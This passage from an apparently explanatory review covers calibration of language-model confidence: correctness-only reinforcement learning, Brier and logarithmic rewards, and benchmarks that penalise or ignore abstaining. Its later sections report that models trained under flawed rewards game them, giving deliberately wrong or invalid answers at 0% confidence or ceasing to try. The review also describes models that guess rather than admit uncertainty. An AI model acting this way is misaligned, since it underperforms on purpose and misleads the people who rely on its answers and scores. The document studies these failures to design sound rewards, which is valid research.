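|---|---|---|---|---|
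| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

(The 0.776 is the mean of the five published scores. The average printed in the paper, 0.796, doesn't match them.)

Ma and colleagues conclude from the rise in PCE for internal confidence that training made the model more overconfident, but the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. PCE counts only part of ECE, so it can't be larger, yet the reported values after training are 0.362 for PCE and 0.248 for ECE. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers. If so, the rise applies only to those bins. Accuracy also rose by about 11 points, roughly as much as confidence did.

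The clearer change is that confidence became more uniform. AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks for internal confidence and on all five for stated confidence, where it ended close to chance. But AUROC rose on three sets of programming problems, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them, so the decline isn't a general rule even within this project.

### The same model under two rewards

Damani and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward more directly. They took one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it twice on the same data with the same algorithm. One version got the correctness-only reward. The other also had to state a confidence $c$, and its reward was

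$$z - (c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. This subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward, and a later section explains why the two parts don't work against each other.

The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The correctness-only version never stated a confidence during training. To get one afterwards, Damani and colleagues added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to the end of its response and let the model fill in the number. They tested both versions on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

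| | Base model | Correctness only | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training lowered ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other datasets, although stated confidence changed by a similar amount on both. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Training raised it to about 100% on both. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, far more than confidence, and grew on the other datasets because accuracy barely changed.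 The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, exactly its error rate, which is what a model gets if it always states 100% confidence.

ECE can be misleading on one of the other datasets, CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. The test was easy enough that the correctness-only version answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, so its near-constant high confidence gave it an ECE of only 0.09, against 0.30 for the version trained on confidence. But its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for the other version.

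The correctness-only version contained more information about its accuracy than its written output showed. Its inflated answer-token probabilities on HotpotQA, mentioned in the first section, had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of the version trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues don't give this figure for the base model, so it isn't clear whether training created this information, preserved it or removed some of it.

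When the experiment was repeated on 15,000 mathematics problems, correctness-only training raised accuracy from 56.1% to 72.9%, while the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.56 to 0.47. When the reward also covered stated confidence, accuracy was 72.7% and AUROC was 0.67. This time the correctness-only model's answer tokens were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but a simple linear classifier reading the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.65, and a second 7B model trained to judge its written solutions reached 0.78. The solutions therefore still contained much of the information about whether the answers were correct, though the second model had learned how to find it from an answer key.

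The loss was smaller in other models. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive post-training, stayed at 0.53, and on other datasets it rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Correctness-only training didn't do much harm to these models, but it didn't fix the problem.

The reward accounts for most of the difference in results, although the version trained on confidence was also instructed to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only version the same instructions, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the confidence-trained version to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

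They also tried several other rewards on HotpotQA:

| What the reward scores | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Correctness and confidence, with a logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Confidence only, training the whole response | 0% | – | 0 |
| Confidence only, training just the analysis and the number | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

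The two versions rewarded only for confidence started from the correctness-only model. When training covered the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Those answers are always wrong, so that confidence is perfectly calibrated. When training covered only the analysis and the confidence number, the model kept its accuracy and became fairly well calibrated, but its confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

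Damani and colleagues suspect that a correctness-only model is a poor starting point for confidence training. The formula for the average push supports this, because the push on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that says 100% almost every time gets almost no practice at saying 40%, even once training rewards it for doing so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three recent models, before any confidence training, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems.

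### Reasoning models that state confidence well

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained on correctness alone as systematically overconfident. Other experiments seem to contradict this. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

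Higher accuracy doesn't explain this result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the higher AUROC, 0.721 against 0.643. Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the models do while reasoning, such as trying another answer or rechecking a step. When they removed these passages from one model's reasoning and asked again for its confidence, its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734, with no loss of accuracy.

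Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. For GLM-4, AUROC on trivia rose from 0.631 to 0.796. So the benefit comes at least partly from the reasoning itself, and a model can get it without reinforcement learning. Several of the six reasoning models had themselves learned to reason by fine-tuning on another model's examples. Yoon and colleagues also report a large gain for Qwen3 when its reasoning mode is on. This would be a clean comparison within one model, but the published figures for that mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, so one set is probably a mistake.

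More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no consistent gain from forcing models to keep reasoning after they had finished. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning allowance grew from 0 to 384 tokens. However, the model's task was to predict how confident experts were in statements from climate reports, not to judge its own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which used prompts to control how long models reasoned, also reports that reasoning inflates stated confidence.

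These comparisons mix the effects of reasoning with those of training. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, come closer to separating them, because two of their models are reinforcement-learned versions of two others in the study. Both starting models had already learned long reasoning from examples. The smaller, with 14 billion parameters, then had reinforcement learning on programming problems:

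| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.847 → 0.873 |
| Graduate-level science | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.737 → 0.779 |
| Questions from many disciplines | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.633 → 0.627 |
| Logic puzzles | 58.7% → 62.7% | 0.265 → 0.222 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.766 → 0.797 |

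Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration. But average stated confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, hardly moved, so the better calibration came from higher accuracy, as in the 40-to-63 example. AUROC improved on three of the four tests, which is better evidence that the model gained self-knowledge, though a change in which questions it gets wrong could also raise AUROC.

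The results for the 32-billion-parameter pair are harder to explain away. On competition mathematics, accuracy in these tests fell from 65.7% to 51.3%, but ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.183, so average confidence must have dropped by about 20 points. AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928. On factual questions, where long reasoning helps less, AUROC changed little for either model. Both models also answered "I don't know" far less often than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but that change came with the fine-tuning on reasoning examples, not the reinforcement learning.

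The results of Zeng and colleagues contradict the claim that correctness-only training always makes stated confidence worse. They are consistent with the derivation, which implies only that this reward leaves stated confidence untrained and doesn't predict which way it will drift. The direction may depend on how the training affects the reasoning. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens per response, which left little room to consider a second answer before committing to the first. The models in *Thinking Out Loud* wrote long chains of reasoning from the start, and a reward for correct answers encourages a model to keep detours that catch errors. Any doubts that come up along the way are then in the text when the model states its confidence. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group tested it by training one model under the same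 reward with both short and long reasoning.

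## How tests that give no credit for "I don't know" select models

A developer can change how its models handle doubt by selecting them for accuracy, even if it never trains them to guess. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model that know the same facts and differ only in how readily they guess. The version that guesses most will have the highest accuracy, so a developer that selects for accuracy will keep that version and reuse its training recipe for the next model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this selection happens throughout development, because developers use test scores to choose data, network designs and training algorithms.

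Now suppose Split's confidence levels of 90% and 15% are the exact chances that its answers are right. If it answers all 100 questions on a test, it gets on average 54 of its 60 high-confidence answers and 6 of its 40 low-confidence answers right, for an accuracy of 60%. If it abstains on the 40 low-confidence questions, it avoids 34 errors but its accuracy drops to 54%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the version that guesses. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish Split from Flat, so selecting models by accuracy favours guessing and doesn't reward discrimination.

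### Why abstaining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof assumes that at least one of the $n$ possible answers is correct. The answers' chances of being correct then add up to at least 1, so the most likely one has a chance of at least $1/n$. For example, a model with no idea of someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date. The result also covers models that can search the web, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful.

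Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model must make errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. "Calibrated" here has the weak sense from their argument about the slope of the loss. Apart from small correction terms, the error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. That share estimates how often the model will encounter a fact it has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model has learned that text about a birthday usually gives a date, so it also supplies dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can teach the model to abstain on questions about such facts, but a right-or-wrong test gives it no credit for doing so.

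Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), which also reports a calibration error but uses accuracy as its main score. In three of the nine, a language model checks the answers and may occasionally accept a wrong one, which slightly increases the incentive to bluff. In the tenth benchmark, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" would probably score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

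The survey shows what the leaderboards counted, but not how any developer chose between two models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini, so accuracy on a single test can't have been decisive in at least that case.

### Setting a price for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns on average

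$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make a chosen threshold $t$ the break-even point, set $L = t/(1-t)$. The average gain from answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

so answering pays only if confidence exceeds $t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, but a penalty of 2 breaks even at 67%. The 2026 version uses 3.) Giving credit of $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive, and may be easier to explain.

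The table gives average scores over 100 questions for Split and for a version of Flat that follows the rule by abstaining whenever its 60% confidence is below the threshold.

| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | Split, answering everything | Split, abstaining at 15% | Flat, following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 36 | 0 |
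| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 | 0 |

The American SAT and GRE once penalized wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and applying it in the main benchmarks rather than in separate tests of hallucination (the usual name for plausible falsehoods from a language model). When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that guesses more will score best under some penalties, and one that abstains more will score best under others.

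The ideal is behavioural calibration, which means that at every stated threshold the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. A tester can check this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. Flat, which is 60% sure of every answer, passes the check by answering everything at a threshold of 50% and nothing at 75%. Behavioural calibration, like ordinary calibration, therefore doesn't require discrimination between right and wrong answers.

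The scores do reward discrimination, however. With a penalty of 1, Split can score 48 and Flat only 20, although their accuracy is the same when both answer everything. A developer who adopted such a test would have a reason to improve discrimination, which a test of accuracy alone doesn't give. But the developer could also raise the score just by making the model more cautious. Split goes from 20 to 48 by abstaining where its confidence is already low.

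Yona and colleagues suspect that models can mostly just become more cautious, because they may lack the information to separate their remaining errors from their correct answers. They believe models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. They argue that developers are often unwilling to lose so many correct answers, and they would rather have models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or withheld gives no credit for such hedges. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

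### Telling caution from discrimination

A newer model may make fewer errors because it has a higher threshold for answering, so it declines more questions but is no better at judging which ones it would get wrong. Or it may have become better at choosing which questions to decline. One way to tell is to run the test twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess. The second run shows how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

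Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the normal test therefore came from caution, not a lack of knowledge.

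The two runs also give a rough measure of GPT-5-mini's discrimination. If the instruction changed whether the model answered but not what it answered, then in the normal run it answered 73% of the questions it could get right (16.0 out of 21.8) and 27% of those it would get wrong (20.8 out of 76.7). Treating "answered" and "declined" as two levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.73, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was therefore more likely to decline questions it would get wrong, though it also declined about a quarter of those it could get right. The same calculation is not very informative for o4-mini, which declined too few questions to show whether it could choose them well.

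A larger experiment tested whether a stated penalty would change which system a developer prefers. Kalai and colleagues gave four models a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They ran SimpleQA with and without the check, first with no mention of scoring and then with the scoring rule in the prompt. Each entry in the table shows the result for the model alone, followed by the result with the check. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the published net score, so it may be off by a point.

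| | Correct, scoring not mentioned | Wrong, scoring not mentioned | Correct, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

In the ordinary test, the check removed many errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so anyone selecting by accuracy would have dropped it. For GPT-5, it removed 30 errors and 7 correct answers per hundred questions. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because abstaining can't help there, and the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

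Stating the penalty also helped by itself. Without the check, GPT-5's net score with a penalty of 1 was 5 when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. No training took place, so the models were using information they already had. The check raised scores further, which may have been due to the extra information in a second answer, added caution, or both. The models did need more caution, because without the check all four had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by declining every question.

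These experiments show that the wording of a test can reverse a choice between two existing systems, but not what developers would build if such tests became standard.

### What released models do

The most extensive current results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which models answer 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, without search or other tools. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't give a numerical penalty. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct one adds,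 so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%.

At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% wrong. As in the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, the highest accuracy didn't bring the highest score when wrong answers lost points.

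Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly correctly or declined. A low rate can come from good discrimination or from declining nearly everything. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board for the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Judging discrimination also requires knowing how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly, which a single run doesn't show.

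Some newer models are more accurate but no better at declining the questions they would miss. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, with Claude Fable 5. (A small part of the output came from other Claude models, to which Anthropic diverts requests that its safety filters flag.)

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% |
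| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Omniscience Index | 43.4 | 43.4 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The newer model answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 1.8 points more incorrectly. A lower confidence threshold for answering could produce this result without any change in knowledge or discrimination, if the model answered another 3.6% of the questions and got half of them right. The index adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each error, so these extra answers would raise accuracy and leave the index unchanged. More knowledge combined with worse discrimination could produce the same figures. Only a run in which both models had to answer every question could show which happened.

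Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The index can rise along with the hallucination rate only if accuracy goes up, so Opus 5 knew more answers, but on the questions it didn't get right, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Fable 5 had taken first place in June 2026 by 7 points, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to higher accuracy. These results fit the view of Yona and colleagues that models improve mostly by learning more facts.

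OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest exception. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. A higher threshold for answering can't explain this alone, because it would reduce the number of correct answers. Astra must have gained knowledge, discrimination or both. The result is consistent with better discrimination but doesn't prove it, because Astra could have gained only knowledge while its threshold also rose.

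In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the revised test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The model therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines, or only partly answers, about 9%. When even the leading model doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it holds back.

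Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. Neither has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so their accuracy can't be above about 66%. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate answers 50% of questions correctly and therefore 2% incorrectly. Fable 5.2 beats it by 67 to 48 if the penalty for an error is 1, but loses by −29 to 32 if the penalty is 9. The second comparison is unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if it had been told the penalty would be 9. Kalai and colleagues want to avoid this problem by stating the penalty.

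Two other tests give similar results. Yona and colleagues plotted published results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors also gave fewer correct answers. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer, such as those that lack necessary information. Yona and colleagues cite its finding that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, which agrees with the previous section's observation that models with long reasoning say "I don't know" less often. The finding is compatible with better discrimination in the confidence these models state, because a model can rank its answers well and still set its threshold for answering too low.

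Leaderboards have begun to change since the 2025 survey. Early in 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of the many tests in its Intelligence Index that the best models had largely mastered. One of the new tests, AA-Omniscience, measures whether models can recall facts without guessing, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the current version of the index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

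These weights discourage guessing, but they don't set a fixed confidence threshold for answering. For a model that gets 30% of the questions right and half of the rest wrong, one more answer raises the combined score only if it is more than 53% likely to be correct. For a model that gets 60% right and half of the rest wrong, the threshold is 77%. At Fable 5.2's level, even a correct answer can lower the score. If that model replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a correct answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its errors as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly would also rise, from 12 out of 21 to 12 out of 20. The contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00. A plain penalty for each error avoids this problem because a correct answer always scores higher than an abstention.

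## Rewards that score the answer and the confidence together

The reward $z-(c-z)^2$ combines correctness, $z$, with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence, $c$. The surest way to avoid the penalty is to give an answer that is bound to be wrong and state 0% confidence in it, but Damani and colleagues prove that this never beats an honest attempt.

Take an answer that has, as far as the model can tell, probability $p$ of being correct. The expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

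$$p-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

Once the model has chosen its answer, only the last term depends on $c$, so the best confidence is $c=p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0.

The average reward over many questions is accuracy minus the Brier score. Splitting the Brier score as before gives

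$$\text{average reward}=\bar a^2-\text{reliability}+\text{resolution},$$

so accuracy, calibration and discrimination each have their own term. Flat earns 0.36 per question and Split earns 0.585. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, both calibration and discrimination did improve.

### How a small change breaks the reward

Suppose a developer triples the penalty to improve calibration. An answer with probability $p=0.1$ of being correct, given with an honest confidence of 0.1, now scores $0.1-3(0.09)=-0.17$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher, at 0.

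The logarithmic score has the same fault. It adds $\ln c$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for an error. If an answer has a probability $p=0.1$ of being correct, giving it and reporting $c=0.1$ earns $0.1+0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9=-0.23$ on average. A deliberate error reported with $c=0$ earns 0, which is higher. The table gives the average reward for an honest report under each rule.

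| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus Brier penalty | Minus three times Brier penalty | With logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With the tripled penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the attempt's chance of being right is below 67%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

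A short calculation shows what separates the good reward from the bad ones. Let a correct answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and an error earn $g(c)$. An honest model earns $W(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$, and the slope of this is

$$W'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\bigl[p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the gain from moving the stated confidence away from $p$, which is zero if stating $p$ earns the highest expected reward. So a better chance of being right raises the expected reward only where a correct answer earns more than an error *at the same confidence*. This gap is $2c$ for the original reward, which is never negative. It is $6c-2$ for the tripled penalty, which is negative below 33%. It is $1+\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ for the logarithmic score, which is negative below 27% and falls without limit as $c$ approaches zero. A developer can repair the Brier version by giving the penalty a weight of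 1 or less. No positive weight fully repairs the logarithmic version, but forbidding confidences very close to zero does.

### The conditions for a sound reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which pairs of smooth functions $f$ and $g$ are safe from this kind of gaming. There must be a function $h$ such that

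$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c)\le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+).$$

The equality sets the bracketed term above to zero. Because of the sign of $h$, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for an error. The last condition compares the two rewards as confidence approaches zero. If a correct answer earns at least as much as an error there, it does so at every confidence, since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases.

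If $h$ is strictly negative, no other report earns as much on average as the honest one. Damani and colleagues' reward has $h=-2$, so it meets this stricter condition. The correctness-only reward has $f=1$, $g=0$ and $h=0$, so Tan and colleagues class it as "weakly" safe. It gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. The tripled penalty fails the last condition, because a correct answer at zero confidence earns −2 and an error earns 0.

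A model can game the reward without giving up on a question completely. With the tripled penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.33 if it tries every time. If it instead tries a third of the time, writes nonsense otherwise, and always states 10% confidence, it is right 10% of the time and its average reward rises to −0.17. Its calibration is perfect, so ECE would not reveal the problem.

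The error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests lead to the same family of rewards. Recall that at threshold $t$ a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$. Imagine a grader who applies many thresholds at once, with weights $w(t)$, and counts the model as answering only at thresholds below its stated confidence. The rewards are then

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

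Tan and colleagues prove that such a reward is at least weakly safe whenever the weights are continuous and non-negative and these integrals are finite. They also prove the converse, that every reward meeting their conditions has this form plus a fixed amount for correct answers and a fixed amount, no larger, for errors. The correctness-only reward consists of only the fixed amounts.

Weights of $2(1-t)$ reproduce the Brier version. An honest model's expected gain is $(p-t)/(1-t)$ at each threshold below $p$, so its weighted total is $\int_0^p 2(p-t)\,dt=p^2$. These weights favour low thresholds, where the penalties for errors are small. Equal weights give $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, which penalises confident errors much more. If the true chance is 90%, stating 99% then lowers the expected reward by 0.14 and stating 81% lowers it by 0.03, whereas under the Brier version either misstatement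 lowers it by 0.008. A developer can therefore choose which way a model will tend to err and still keep honesty optimal. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models generally became less overconfident under rewards that penalise overconfidence more.

### Gaming in trained models

In an artificial task, Damani and colleagues showed a model up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had it predict the next draw. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0. It did not have to discover this strategy, because the prompt had mentioned the invalid answer as an option when unsure. Trained with the Brier penalty instead, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. They saw no gaming of the reward when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA.

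Tan and colleagues found it on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and measured accuracy:

| Questions | Correctness only | Minus Brier penalty | Minus twice Brier penalty | With logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| HotpotQA with passages removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| The same, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
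| The same, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath (mathematics), easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath (mathematics), hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |

Doubling the penalty makes a deliberate error the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%. Where passages were missing, the model with the doubled penalty lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it had stopped trying on questions it was likely to get wrong. On DeepMath, where even the correctness-only model got about half of the easy questions right, the model with the doubled penalty stopped trying altogether. Some of the models in these experiments answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

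A model may not exploit a loophole, however. On BigMath's hard questions, the model with the doubled penalty kept trying, although it got only about a third of them right. Tan and colleagues also tested a logarithmic score with a weight of about 0.19 and did not allow confidences below about 0.5%. Gaming could not increase the reward in that range, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

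Training with the single Brier penalty kept accuracy within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset, and on BigMath it produced a well-calibrated model. But meeting the conditions did not always protect accuracy. The equal-weight version meets them strictly, yet its accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33.1%, 20 points below that of correctness-only training.

One possible reason is that the conditions require a correct answer to earn more than an error, but don't require the difference to be large. At 20% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 more than an error under the correctness-only reward, 0.4 more with the Brier penalty and 0.22 more with equal weights. On hard questions, the reward may therefore be too weak a signal for the model to learn from, even though answering correctly is still the best strategy.

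### The dispute over accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is more basic, because in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy always makes calibration worse.

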